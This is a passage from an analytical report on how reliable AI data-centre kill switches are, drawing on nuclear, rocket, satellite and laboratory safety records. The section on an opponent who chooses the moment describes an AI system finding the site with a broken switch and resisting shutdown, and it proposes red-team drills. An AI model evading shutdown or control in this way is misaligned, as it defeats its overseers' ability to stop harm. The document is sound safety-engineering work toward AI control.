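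Rocket launches offer a closer parallel to a kill switch. A flight termination system destroys a rocket, or shuts down its engines, if the rocket strays towards people. The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the system to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, the same standard as the 3,000 trials. Testing it on 3,000 rockets is impractical, so the launch company has to demonstrate the figure by analysis. The text that CustomsMobile reproduces applies the always/never pair to the ground equipment that sends the commands, so no single fault may stop that equipment from working or make it send an unwanted destruct command. Newer launch rules, described in the Federal Register (2025), accept a less reliable system where a failure would endanger few people. Regulators could vary the standard for AI sites in the same way, with the strictest for those running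 the most capable models.

An AI company could run far more tests than a rocket company can. If the imagined data centre switched off each of its 200 racks once a month, it would complete 2,400 trials in a year and 3,000 in 15 months. At an hour each, the tests would take up about 0.14 per cent of its computing time. They would provide good evidence about the rack breakers but not about any step that happens only once for the whole site, such as the manager's decision.

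### Why most activations would be false

Suppose 100 sites each have a kill switch that activates automatically when monitoring detects an emergency, and each switch has one false activation every five years. Together they have 20 false activations a year, or 400 in 20 years. If there is one real emergency across all the sites in those 20 years, only about one activation in 400 is real, even if the switches never miss an emergency.

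The switches are still useful at one in 400, or 0.25 per cent. In the earlier example, cutting power to the agents' racks was worthwhile above 0.1 per cent, so the site should do it every time. Destroying the accelerators made sense only above about 22 per cent, so the site should not do that.

People who have seen 50 false activations and no real one will stop believing the next. Ye warns that frequent false triggers undermine operators' trust and lead them to bypass the safety device, temporarily or permanently. If staff bypass the switch 10 per cent of the time, its chance of failure on demand rises by about ten percentage points, and it no longer matters whether it has one breaker or two.

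For half of all activations to be real, each site could have only one false trigger every 2,000 years. Better breakers alone can't achieve this, because most false triggers would probably come from the monitoring. A second check can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If staff find a sign that is 100 times more likely in a real emergency than in a false alarm, the chance that the emergency is real rises from one in 400 to about one in five. But the check takes time, and some real emergencies won't show the sign.

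### Sagan, Perrow and the case against more safeguards

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe, because backups make it more complex. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of close calls with American nuclear weapons, builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow held that some technologies are so complex, and trouble spreads through them so quickly, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually.

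One of Sagan's examples is the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The bomber circled near an early-warning radar as a backup, so that if the radar went silent, commanders could find out whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or a communications line had failed. The bomber carried four nuclear weapons, which a fire destroyed without a nuclear detonation. If one had detonated at the base, Sagan argued, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, and commanders might have mistaken this for the start of a war.

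The beta correction accounts reasonably well for common causes, which are one part of Sagan's argument, but the formulas leave out the other part, how people respond to a backup. Suppose one operator watching the agents would notice 90 per cent of emergencies. Two equally careful operators, working independently, would together miss only 1 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is watching, and notices only 65 per cent, together they miss about 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one careful operator alone. Managers may also take more risks because they have a backup. If a company cuts its chance of failure ninefold by installing a second breaker, but then gives its agents work that is nine times as likely to cause an emergency, it is no safer than before.

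Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work every day but have few serious accidents. They attributed this to the fact that leaders put safety first, crews train constantly, people check one another's work, and even junior staff can stop an operation. Redundancy seemed to work there, among people as well as machines.

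Sagan replied that a good record may be partly due to luck, and that organisations have reasons to hide their near misses, so they learn less from them than the Berkeley group supposed. Weaver cites Sagan's book on the early nuclear weapons programme, where people assumed that careful design and strict procedures were enough and pointed to the absence of accidental explosions as proof.

Sagan seems to have the stronger case for AI kill switches at present. A carrier's crew can practise on hundreds of landings, while a data centre's night staff might never see a real emergency. Frequent drills would narrow this gap in experience. The Berkeley group's findings also support making someone clearly responsible for each safeguard, so that each operator is less tempted to leave it to the other.

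### An opponent who chooses the moment

All these formulas describe faults that happen at random. Such faults occur independently of emergencies, so a breaker's average chance of being broken is also the chance that it is broken when staff need it. This is no longer true if an opponent causes the emergency and can choose when and where to act.

With 100 sites and a 1 per cent chance of failure at each, one site on average has a broken switch at any time. A random emergency would probably happen at a site where the switch works. But an intruder or AI system that could identify the site with the broken switch would start there, which would raise the chance of failure on demand from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. Owners therefore have good reason to keep test results and maintenance schedules off any network that the AI systems can reach.

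An opponent can also be a common cause of failure. Two breakers that take commands over the same network might have a beta of 10 per cent for ordinary faults, but close to 100 per cent for failures caused by someone who controls that network. Thousands of tests without a failure provide little evidence about this case, because nobody was trying to interfere during them.

The Department of Defense relies on engineering assessments and force-on-force exercises, rather than failure rates, to show that it can keep attackers away from nuclear weapons. In these exercises, one team attacks and another defends. An AI company could run a similar exercise in which one team plays the AI agents and tries to keep the racks running while staff try to shut them down. If the team failed 20 times, the company would have useful evidence that its switch works, but a more capable opponent might still succeed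 on the first attempt.

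## False triggers

A false trigger, in which a switch stops a machine when nothing is wrong, can have three causes. The equipment may act by itself because a part has failed or one of its own sensors has given a wrong reading. A person may set it off by accident, for example by mistaking an emergency power-off button for a door release. Or the switch and its operators may work correctly but act on wrong or missing information. Better parts prevent equipment faults and a cover over the button prevents accidental presses, but neither helps when the information is wrong or missing.

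### A fire system that stopped trading in seven countries

On 18 April 2018 the fire suppression system in a data centre at Upplands-Väsby, north of Stockholm, released its gas when there was no fire. Data centres often use inert gas because it pushes out the oxygen a fire needs without wetting the equipment. According to Quartz, the gas came out so loudly that the noise damaged the servers Nasdaq used for its exchanges. Trading stopped in Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Iceland and the three Baltic states, and Sweden's debt office postponed a bond auction.

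An equipment fault shut down Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges, though it is less clear which part failed. Metropolitan.fi's *Nasdaq operated stock exchanges in Europe halted by fire extinguisher sound* says that a false fire alarm released fire-extinguishing gas, and that the sound destroyed hard drives. In BloombergQuint's *Nasdaq Reviews Nordic Shutdown as Regulators Question Backups* (2018), Nasdaq blames an "errant" fire system and says it will look for the root cause.

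Nasdaq had a backup site, but the markets didn't reopen until shortly after 2 p.m. because staff first had to verify that every system there was working. Two days later, Nasdaq dropped its plan to return to the main site the following Monday and said it would stay on the backup site until further notice (Nasdaq, 2018).

The gas release almost certainly lasted no more than a few minutes. The length of a false stop depends mostly on what the switch damages and what people check before they restart. Cutting power to a few racks should do much less damage than the gas did. But before restarting AI agents that might be dangerous, staff would also have to make sure the trigger was false.

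### Reactors that shut down without a reason

The most detailed figures on false triggers come from American nuclear reactors, whose owners must report unplanned shutdowns to the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines a scram, also called a trip, as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods. Either the protection system or an operator can trigger one.

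Scrams at American nuclear plants have become much rarer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* counts over 500 in 1985 and about 50 in the 2007 fiscal year, when the country had 104 reactors. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) tracks "general transients", the unplanned trips that didn't directly affect a plant's ability to remove heat from the reactor. In boiling-water reactors, one of the two American types, these fell from 3.09 per reactor per year of operation in 1988 to 0.44 in 2022. The two types together had 34 in 2022, or about one for every two and a half years that a reactor ran.

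Most of these shutdowns were probably not false triggers, because the counts include trips that operators ordered and trips that responded to real faults. *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to separating false triggers from the rest. Out of 383 trips between January 2007 and July 2012, it examines 96 that a better system or process might have prevented. The largest group, 26 trips, began in the controls for the water that feeds the plant's steam supply. In those cases there was a real fault, and the protection system generally worked as intended.

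Only 16 of the 96 trips began in the protection system itself. American reactors ran for a total of about 520 years in that period, by Johnson and Ma's figures, so the protection system caused one false trip for every 32 years of operation. The true rate may be higher, because Quinn and colleagues left out trips that they thought no design could have prevented. That is still a respectable record compared with the earlier example of 100 AI sites, where each switch activated falsely every five years.

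Equipment faults caused nine of the 16 trips: seven failed electronic components, one failed relay and one design flaw. Human error caused the other seven. Technicians or operators made five of those errors, and the other two were in the written procedures they were following.

Most of the 16 trips happened during maintenance or testing. A protection system has several channels, each with its own sensors, and more than one must trip to shut down the reactor. To test a channel, a technician puts it into its tripped state, which should do nothing by itself. But if a fault has already tripped another channel, there may be enough tripped channels to shut down the reactor. In eight of the 16 cases, a failed component combined with a test in this way. In five, a channel had been half-tripped without anyone knowing.

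Quinn and colleagues suggest two remedies, an automatic indicator that shows when a channel has tripped and longer intervals between tests. The indicator is the better idea. Suppose each test of a switch has a 1 in 500 chance of setting it off by mistake. Monthly tests would cause a false trigger about every 42 years, and yearly tests about every 500 years. But switching from monthly to yearly tests would also make the switch about 12 times as likely to fail when needed.

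A reactor has to keep running while technicians test its protection system, but an AI company can move the work off a data-centre rack before testing its breaker. A mistake during the test would then disrupt almost nothing.

A false trip shuts a nuclear reactor down for about two days, according to Quinn and colleagues. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally by an industry website, gives an average of about 11 days to return to full power over the last five years. That average includes shutdowns after real faults, which may need long repairs, so two days is probably the better estimate for a false trip.

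Nuclear plants have reduced scrams since 1985 while keeping the protection in place. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to report serious events immediately. It also began collecting, analysing and publishing more data on plant performance, and paid more attention to human error. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, but people need records of false trips to fix their causes. AI companies could start keeping such records with the first switch they install.

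### A rocket that was flying normally

Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. Ground tracking equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket four minutes after liftoff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). Safety officials followed their standard procedure and ended the flight with an onboard system that shuts down the engines, although the rocket was 224 kilometres up and on course for orbit.

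SatNews (2017) gives the cause as a "data loss time out", meaning the data had been missing for longer than the rules allowed. The equipment at fault belonged to a contractor. SpaceTech Asia reports that the contractor hadn't switched on forward error correction, in which the transmitter adds extra bits to a signal so the receiver can repair errors. Peter Beck, Rocket Lab's chief executive, blamed "an incorrect tick box".

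Rocket Lab's finding that its rocket was fine is probably right. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its investigators reviewed more than 25,000 channels of flight data, and the Federal Aviation Administration oversaw their work.

The officials were also right to end the flight, because a rocket they can't track might be heading for a town and they couldn't wait two months for an investigation. The termination system worked perfectly and would have passed any reliability test, so making it more reliable wouldn't have saved the flight. AI companies might make the same mistake if they test their breakers thoroughly but never check the settings of the monitoring system that alerts people to open them.

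### Satellites that destroyed themselves

The Soviet Union built a dead man's switch into its first early-warning satellites, which watched for American missile launches. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that each carried a self-destruct package that activated if the satellite lost contact with ground control. Before the Soviet Union removed the packages in 1983, they destroyed 11 of 31 satellites.

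Podvig's table of launches lists 14 satellites as self-destructed, not 11, and suggests that many of them had little value left to lose. Three had failed to reach their working orbit, three others never had a stable one, and another blew up in 1986, more than two years after it had stopped working. The other seven might have been worth saving. Some of those may have gone silent because they were already broken, but the self-destruct packages made it impossible to find out. Early models were unreliable, and only seven of the first 13 worked for more than 100 days.

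On 10 May 2001 a fire at the control station south-west of Moscow cut communication with all four of the satellites then watching from highly elliptical orbits. If they had carried the old packages, all four might have destroyed themselves. Instead, the military regained some control through other stations. The main station reopened in August, and in September one satellite began manoeuvres that seemed meant to return it to its working orbit. The other three had drifted so far out of position that they were very unlikely to recover.

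A fire at the authoriser's building could stop chips that depend on regular licences, but the chips would work again when the licences resumed. It is hard to tell from a missing signal what has gone wrong, which is a strong reason to let a dead man's switch turn hardware off but never destroy it.

### The false missile alarm of 1983

The same satellites came close to causing a much more serious false trigger in 1983. Podvig writes that investigators later blamed software that couldn't properly handle reflections of the sun. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction rather than an attack.

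The Soviet Union had other protections against false alarms besides Petrov's judgement. The designers had arranged the orbits so that several satellites could watch the same area, since sunlight was less likely to blind them all. The Soviet Union also had radars, which would detect incoming warheads later in their flight and by a different physical principle. Podvig argues that early warning played only a limited role in Soviet nuclear operations, partly because the system had never covered every place a missile might come from.

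The danger would have been greater if the Soviet Union had relied on launching its missiles before incoming ones arrived. Podvig explains that this policy leaves so little time that the procedures for assessing a warning have to be almost automatic, and people may be unable to recognise an error before they act on it.

An AI kill switch that acts automatically on an alarm from the monitoring system can also trigger falsely. That is usually acceptable if the switch only cuts power, but staff should check the alarm independently before destroying anything. For example, if the alarm is about data that the agents are sending out, staff could phone the company the agents seem to be attacking. The racks could stay off during the call, which might take ten minutes.

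### Delays, covers and bypasses

People lose trust in a switch that keeps going off falsely, which is known as alarm fatigue. They also start changing the equipment. Some of these changes are sensible, but others defeat the switch's purpose.

The mildest remedy is to add a delay. Suppose accelerators need a message every minute, as in Nitzberg's proposal, and the connection drops out once a day for an average of ten seconds. If the lengths of the dropouts follow an exponential distribution, about one in 400 lasts longer than a minute, so the chips would stop by mistake about once a year. Allowing two minutes would reduce that to once in about 450 years. Real dropouts don't follow the distribution this neatly, and no tolerable delay would be long enough to repair a severed cable, but the extra minute is worthwhile because it would prevent most of the false triggers caused by brief dropouts.

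A hinged cover over the emergency power-off button is cheaper still. It makes the button hard to press by accident and adds only a second or two to an emergency shutdown. There is no good argument against fitting one in the imagined data centre, where one press stops 3,600 accelerators.

| Change | False triggers it prevents | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Those from short breaks in contact | The attack goes on during the delay |
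| Cover | Accidental presses | A second or two |
| Second check | Those where the two checks rely on different evidence | Minutes, unless the power is already off |
| Bypass | All of them | The switch doesn't work |

The clearest case of people removing a switch altogether is the Soviet Union's removal of self-destruct packages from its satellites, probably because of the losses. The decision looks right. The country needed at least four working satellites for continuous coverage and for years struggled to keep even two in service, so it couldn't spare the ones that went silent. Staff can also leave a safeguard in place but make it useless, as the U.S. Air Force did with the codes for its Minuteman missiles, according to one disputed account.

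Bypassing the switch is sometimes necessary, for instance while an electrician works on the breaker. The length of the bypass matters most. A bypass of eight hours every month leaves the switch out of action about 1 per cent of the time. If someone forgets to remove a bypass for five weeks, the switch is out of action for about 10 per cent of that year. A bypass that expires automatically after a shift would prevent this, but staff who are tired of false triggers will probably renew it. The only lasting solution is to fix whatever keeps setting the switch off.

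### What a false stop costs

The main consequences of a false stop at an AI site are lost computing, damaged hardware and harm to users. As a rough assumption, suppose each accelerator rents for $3 an hour. The 14,400 in the imagined data centre would then earn $43,200 an hour when all are in use.

If a training run saves its state every hour, a stop at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average. If the site then takes four hours to restart, the total loss is four and a half hours, or about $194,000. Saving every ten minutes would reduce the loss only to about $176,000, because most of it comes from the restart. Embedded locks like Petrie's would lengthen the restart, since every chip would need new licences.

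Damaged hardware could cost more than the lost time. Accelerators cool quickly when they lose power and heat up again when they restart, which strains the joints between parts that expand at different rates. If one in 1,000 failed to restart, the site would lose about 14, worth some $430,000 at $30,000 each. Staff can limit the electrical strain by restarting the racks a few at a time, but this prolongs the outage.

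On these assumptions, a false stop costs roughly $625,000 if it affects the whole site and half that if it affects only the agents' 100 racks. The earlier example assumed that stopping those racks would cost $1 million. With the lower figure, cutting their power to prevent that example's $1 billion attack would be worthwhile once the chance of a real attack exceeded about 0.03 per cent, rather than 0.1 per cent.

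The users' losses could push that threshold back up. Nasdaq's customers lost most of a trading day even though the company had a second site, and a hospital group that couldn't open its patient records might have to postpone operations. If the agents' racks shared a power supply with the hospital's, and an outage did $3 million of harm to patients, the chance of a real attack would have to exceed about 0.3 per cent to justify cutting the power. In the example of 100 sites, only 0.25 per cent of activations were real, so the power cut at such a site should wait for a second check.

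## Safety devices that decay while unused

A kill switch that has never gone off by mistake may be well made, or it may have seized up and be unable to go off at all. A fault in an accelerator usually shows within minutes, because its calculations stop or go wrong. The breaker that feeds it can be stuck closed for years without anyone noticing, because it still carries current normally. Engineers call this a latent fault, meaning a fault in a standby device that stays hidden until somebody tests the device or needs it.

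Unused safety devices decay mostly for ordinary reasons. Metal corrodes, and grease dries out and collects dust until it makes parts stick. Batteries also die, and if one powers the coil that opens a breaker, there is no outward sign that it has died. Some permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, also depend on power sources with a limited life, which technicians have to replace on schedule.

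Spare parts and skills disappear too. A manufacturer may stop making a breaker's trip unit while the breaker is still in service, and the electrician who knew how to adjust it may retire without leaving instructions.

Changes nearby can also defeat a working switch. Suppose a tenant at the imagined data centre brings in racks with their own batteries. The emergency power-off button still opens the same breakers, but those racks keep running on battery power. Or suppose a contractor lays a third fibre cable and doesn't add it to the site's records. Staff can still pull the two fibres they know about, but the site stays connected through the third. Either change undermines the emergency plan, and inspecting the button alone wouldn't reveal it.

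### The wire inside the W47 warhead

The W47 was the warhead of the first Polaris missiles, which American submarines carried from 1960. Its designers wanted it to be one-point safe, meaning that if its explosives went off at a single point, in a fire for example, there would be no significant nuclear explosion. It failed a 1958 test of this, exploding with the force of about 100 tons of TNT. A moratorium on nuclear tests then began, so the designers couldn't test a safer design.

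They added a mechanical safeguard instead. During manufacture, workers folded a wire containing boron and cadmium inside the warhead's plutonium core. Both elements absorb neutrons, which a chain reaction needs to keep going. When the warhead was armed, a small motor would pull the wire out.

The wire tended to become brittle in storage. It could then break or jam on the way out, and the part left inside would make the warhead a dud. One estimate was that 50 to 75 per cent of the warheads would have failed, so on average only four to eight of the 16 missiles on a Polaris submarine would have had a working warhead. The oil on the wire also promoted corrosion of the core. Workers reportedly discovered corroded cores during routine maintenance in the early 1960s, and fixing the wire problem required completely rebuilding the primary, the stage that sets off the rest of the warhead.

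The safety device had therefore disabled the weapon it was protecting, and nobody noticed because the warheads were idle. If a lock in an AI chip jammed in the same way, the chip would stop and its owner would report the fault that day. Latent faults build up in functions people aren't using, such as detonation in a warhead or shutdown in an accelerator.

A single successful test did little to show how reliable the W47 warhead was. On 6 May 1962 the submarine USS Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile into the Pacific, and its W47 exploded with its full expected force. But technicians had modified that warhead beforehand, so it may not have represented the others. Even with an unmodified warhead, one success would have ruled out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

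The W47 later figured in a debate over banning nuclear tests. J. W. Rosengren argued in 1983 that past defects showed how much a ban would undermine the reliability of American weapons. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to him, maintains that the W47 and two other troubled warheads weren't adequately tested before they entered service, and that defects in three more were found and corrected without a nuclear test. The reply's point about non-nuclear testing seems right for the wire. A technician can check whether a motor pulls the wire out of a stored warhead without exploding anything, provided that the wire is as old as the ones in service.

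### Two failed shutdowns at Salem

The automatic shutdown system at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed on 22 and 25 February 1983. Electric power running through two breakers in series held the control rods above the reactor core. If either breaker opened, the rods would fall and stop the reactor.

Each breaker had a shunt trip and an undervoltage attachment, the two kinds of coil that an emergency power-off button can use. The undervoltage attachment released a latch when it lost voltage. The automatic system operated only the undervoltage attachment, while an operator's manual command operated both.

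On 22 February the reactor was starting up, at 20 per cent power, when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled for a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. Three days later the same thing happened at 12 per cent power, and the manual shutdown came after 25 seconds.

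The plant's owner learned of the first failure only after the second. Dircks (1983) recounts in *Salem Restart Status Report* that the company looked more closely at the computer printout from 22 February after NRC inspectors arrived on the 26th and asked questions. The first investigators hadn't checked which part of the system stopped the reactor, because it had stopped when it should.

There had been plenty of warning:

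| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1973 | A breaker of the same type fails a routine test at the H. B. Robinson plant |
| February 1974 | Westinghouse, the maker, advises cleaning and light lubrication, every six months at first |
| 20 August 1982 | A breaker at Salem's Unit 2 fails a routine test |
| 6 January 1983 | One of Unit 2's two breakers fails in a real shutdown, and the other works |
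| January 1983 | The company cleans and lubricates the attachments on Unit 1 |
| 20 February 1983 | Both of Unit 1's breakers work in real shutdowns |
| 22 and 25 February 1983 | Neither works |

The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) lists similar failures at three more plants. Each failure had affected only one of a pair of breakers, so every reactor had still shut down and the problem had seemed tolerable.

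Dircks reports that nobody did preventive maintenance on Salem's breakers between their installation and January 1983. The plant had no written procedure for it. The January work didn't follow Westinghouse's latest advice, and the work orders classed it as unrelated to safety, so no quality inspector reviewed it. Westinghouse's advice had been confusing. The manual warned owners not to relubricate the breakers in the field. Westinghouse's first bulletin of 1974 reversed this but suggested a lubricant that would have collected dirt, and a letter the next month withdrew the suggestion.

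Salem's breakers were used often, though. Staff opened each one every week with the shunt trip and every two months with the undervoltage attachment. Only six of these roughly 58 openings a year tested the part that the automatic system relied on. The NRC's staff thought that wear from frequent use was the most likely cause of the failure, and that the lack of lubrication had hastened it. Dirt, corrosion from the January lubrication and vibration from repeated openings may have contributed. The NRC had the shunt tests cut from weekly to monthly.

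The margin for opening a breaker was small. The attachment had to lift a bar, which Westinghouse said should take no more than 31 ounces of force (the weight of about 880 grams). A laboratory measured six Salem breakers and found that five needed 28 to 30 ounces and the sixth needed 38. Friction had weakened the attachments, and Westinghouse had never set a minimum for the force they had to deliver.

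The choice between the two coils is less simple than it looked for the emergency power-off button. At Salem the wires were intact but the undervoltage latch stuck, and the shunt trip worked instead. A switch with both coils, each on its own circuit, still works if one wire breaks or one latch sticks.

The NRC's analysis of Salem also estimated the risk of common-cause failure. A breaker normally has a 0.15 per cent chance of failing, but if one has failed, the other has a 19 per cent chance of failing too. At those rates, both would fail about once in 3,500 attempts, compared with about once in 440,000 if their failures were independent. The analysis put the chance that each of the two incidents would lead to core damage at 0.23 per cent, partly because it assumed operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand one time in ten.

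### The regulator's response to Salem

The NRC issued its bulletin on the day of the second failure. Owners of similar reactors with this type of breaker had to test the undervoltage attachment by itself within 24 hours, unless they had done so in the previous five days or couldn't test it while the reactor was running. Two weeks later, the NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 83-04* (1983) reported that General Electric breakers had failed tests of the same function, so buying from another maker wouldn't have been enough to fix the problem.

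Salem had to install new attachments. Westinghouse tested each one 25 times, and plant staff then tested it ten more times at half-hour intervals. Thirty-five successes in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 8 per cent, and these tests don't measure how a part will behave after five years of gathering dust. The company therefore also agreed to open a breaker 2,000 times on a bench, half with each coil. The NRC's consultants rejected a plan to allow some failures during the shorter tests, because a single failure meant something was seriously wrong with the mechanism.

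A more useful change was to measure each breaker's opening time every month and compare it with earlier results, because a stiffening latch may open a little later each time before it sticks. At another plant, some control rods moved too slowly during a shutdown in June 1984, and the staff overlooked it. That October, four rods failed to respond, including two of the slow ones, according to an NRC account of the incident.

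In July 1983 the NRC applied the lessons to all American reactors. Its *Issue 75* summarises the requirements. Owners had to investigate every unplanned shutdown before restarting, test equipment after maintenance, and separately test the two ways of opening a breaker. Westinghouse plants also had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip, so that automatic shutdown no longer depended on one latch.

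According to NRC meeting minutes, W. Kerr pointed out that the agency's own task force blamed poor maintenance and poor management, yet its main remedy was an additional shutdown system. He asked how that would address those causes. His question was fair, because a badly run plant can neglect two systems as easily as one. But connecting the shunt trip was cheap and would have opened the breakers automatically on both days.

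### Water in the pipes at Browns Ferry

On 28 June 1980, operators at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama began a routine shutdown for maintenance. The NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 80-17* (1980) reports that 76 of the 185 control rods, all on the east side of the core, did not go in fully. After a second attempt, 59 were still partly out. The operators needed four attempts over 14 minutes to get them all in.

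The rods and their valves were in working order. In this type of reactor, high-pressure water pushes each rod up into the core, and the water on the other side of the piston flows into a set of large pipes that should be empty. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, concludes that the pipes on the east side were already nearly full. He calculated that they had room for about 150 litres, when they should have had room for more than 1,000.

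Designers had foreseen that water might collect there and had installed float switches to shut the reactor down before it became a problem. But the switches were in a tank on the west side, which water from the east reached through about 46 metres of narrow pipe with a drop of only half a metre. The tank could drain faster than the pipe could fill it, so the east pipes could fill up while the switches stayed dry, even with nothing blocking the pipe. Testing the switches would not have revealed this problem, because the switches themselves worked.

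Nobody established why the water was there. The most likely explanation was an obstruction in a drain or vent line, but either the first shutdown attempt flushed it out or the investigators removed it by accident. Some evidence was also lost at Salem, where staff lubricated all but one of the failed attachments soon after the event and could no longer reproduce the fault. The unlubricated one was later damaged. In an emergency the breaker has to work on the first attempt, so anyone who tests one that has not moved for months should record the first attempt before cleaning or oiling anything.

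This risk was partly known. The NRC's *Issue 41 BWR Scram Discharge Volume Systems* cites a bulletin dated 12 June 1980, 16 days before the failure, about the degradation of these same pipes. Lochbaum writes in *Fission Stories #107* that an official study in the 1970s had put the chance of a blockage in the pipes interfering with a shutdown at less than one in 10 million. He adds that the outcome might have been different if the reactor had needed to stop within seconds.

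Investigators also found that a fault in a neighbouring system could defeat the shutdown. Compressed air held the rods' outlet valves closed. If the air pressure dropped but was not lost completely, the valves could drift open and leak water into the pipes while the rods stayed where they were. Lanik estimates that in a bad case 1,400 litres a minute could flow in, filling the pipes on both sides in less than two minutes. Loss of air pressure was fairly common, and the air system wasn't classed as safety equipment. The NRC ordered plants to make low air pressure trigger an automatic shutdown while the pipes still had room for the water.

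In a data centre, breakers that open by remote command may depend on a network switch, a login server and a small power supply that nobody has labelled as part of the kill switch. If the failure of any of these raised an alarm, staff could repair it before an emergency. Alternatively, the breakers could open automatically when one fails, but this would cause more false triggers.

### What a partial test misses

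Staff at both plants regularly tested parts of the shutdown system but missed the fault that mattered. The weekly openings at Salem used the wrong coil, and the float switches at Browns Ferry were in the wrong place.

Standby generators have the same problem. Many owners test theirs every month by running it for a few minutes, which shows that it starts but reveals little about whether it will keep running. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator fails to start one time in 200 and, once running, breaks down on average every 1,000 hours. In a two-day power cut, it would have a 0.5 per cent chance of not starting and a nearly 5 per cent chance of stopping later, for example because a filter clogs or the engine overheats.

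Testing more often doesn't make up for an incomplete test. For the earlier breaker whose yearly test misses a fifth of the dangerous faults, the λT/2 formula gives these results:

| Tests over ten years | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Partial test every year | 2.8% |
| Partial test every month | 2.1% |
| Partial test every month, full test every year | 0.27% |

Doing twelve times as many partial tests removes only a quarter of the risk, because most of the risk comes from faults that partial tests can't find. One full test a year removes most of the remaining risk.

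A full test of an AI kill switch would run from the first alarm until the accelerators were powered off. It would include the manager's decision, the command, the breakers and a check that nothing was still running on an overlooked battery. At a site with other tenants, the test would also shut down their systems, such as a hospital group's patient records system.

### Testing a data centre in sections

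The imagined data centre could get most of the benefit of a full test without stopping the whole site. If each rack had two power feeds, as many do, a technician could open one feed's breaker while the other feed carried the load, then do the same with the feeds reversed. The accelerators would keep running, so the site could run this test every month. It would reveal a jammed breaker but not a third power cable or a battery in the rack.

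Staff could test each hall's emergency power-off button once a year, taking a different hall each quarter. They would first move the hall's work elsewhere, so the hospital's servers would need to run in another hall for a day. Staff should leave a harmless program running on every rack and check from outside that all the racks stop responding when the button is pressed.

Parts that the halls share need a separate test. A control server might handle 50 shutdown commands for one hall but fail at 200. The best time to test the whole site is before the first tenant moves in, when a mistake harms nobody, and staff could repeat the test during any later shutdown for major electrical work. The manager's part is easy to rehearse at any point without cutting power. Somebody phones at three in the morning with a realistic alarm and times the decision.

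| Test | How often | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open one of a rack's two feeds | Monthly | Batteries and unrecorded cables |
| Press the button in one hall | Each hall once a year | Faults in parts that the halls share |
| Stop the whole site | Before opening, then during major works | Anything that decays or changes afterwards |
| Phone the manager | Several times a year, unannounced | Whether the manager would act if it were real |

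The yearly hall tests are the expensive part. On the earlier assumptions about lost rent and accelerators that fail to restart, four tests of four hours each would cost about $605,000 a year. They would lower the chance that a breaker fails on demand by about 1.8 percentage points. If a failed shutdown let a $1 billion attack continue, the tests would pay for themselves only if each site needed an emergency shutdown more than about once every 30 years. In the example of 100 sites, each site needed one every 2,000 years.

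A company that looks only at expected costs would therefore probably skip the full tests, unless it feared an attack that would do far more than $1 billion in damage. But halls have to be powered down occasionally for electrical maintenance anyway, and pressing the button at the start of that work adds almost nothing to the cost. Regulators could also require the test, as the NRC did for reactors, since most of the damage from a failed shutdown would fall on people outside the company.

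Pooling results would make each test more informative. One stuck breaker at one plant looked like bad luck in 1973, but at least five plants had had one by early 1983. Data centres that buy the same breakers could share failure reports in the same way, provided they published them only after repairs, so that an intruder couldn't learn which site's switch was currently broken.

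## Continuous isolation: the record of high-containment laboratories

Isolation has to hold for as long as the dangerous thing is inside, while a breaker that cuts the power has to work for only a fraction of a second, perhaps once in decades. A company might keep a model it doesn't yet trust off the internet for months, but an open connection on a single afternoon could be enough for the model's agents to start breaking into other companies.

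Engineers estimate a switch's chance of failure on demand, but for a barrier in constant use they estimate how often it fails per hour. At one failure per million hours, a single site would have a failure about every 114 years, and 100 sites would together have nearly one a year.

How long each failure lasts matters as much as how often failures happen. If a gap opens once a year, the barrier is open about 0.01 per cent of the time when staff close the gap within an hour, but 25 per cent of the time when nobody notices it for three months.

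High-containment laboratories have kept dangerous pathogens isolated in this way for decades. Their record shows how barriers fail in daily use and how people discover the failures.

### How a laboratory keeps pathogens inside

The main barrier is inward airflow. Exhaust fans draw more air out of the laboratory than supply fans bring in, so the pressure inside is lower than in the corridor and air flows inward through any crack. In many laboratories, the supply fans stop automatically if the exhaust fans fail, because continuing to supply air would push contaminated air out.

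Exhaust air passes through filters that must catch at least 99.97 per cent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which is close to the size that gets through most easily. Level 4 laboratories, the strictest kind, usually have two of these filters in series. If each works as specified, about one particle in 11 million gets past both. A badly fitted frame can let air flow around a filter, so technicians test the filters in place.

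People enter through an airlock with interlocked doors, which can't both be open at once. Solid waste goes through an autoclave, a chamber of hot, pressurised steam. A treatment plant heats liquid waste or adds chemicals to it before it reaches the public drains. The air ducts have dampers, flaps that can seal the room, and a spring closes them when the power fails.

| Barrier | What it needs | What happens when the power fails |
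|---|---|---|
| Inward airflow | Fans that never stop | It stops |
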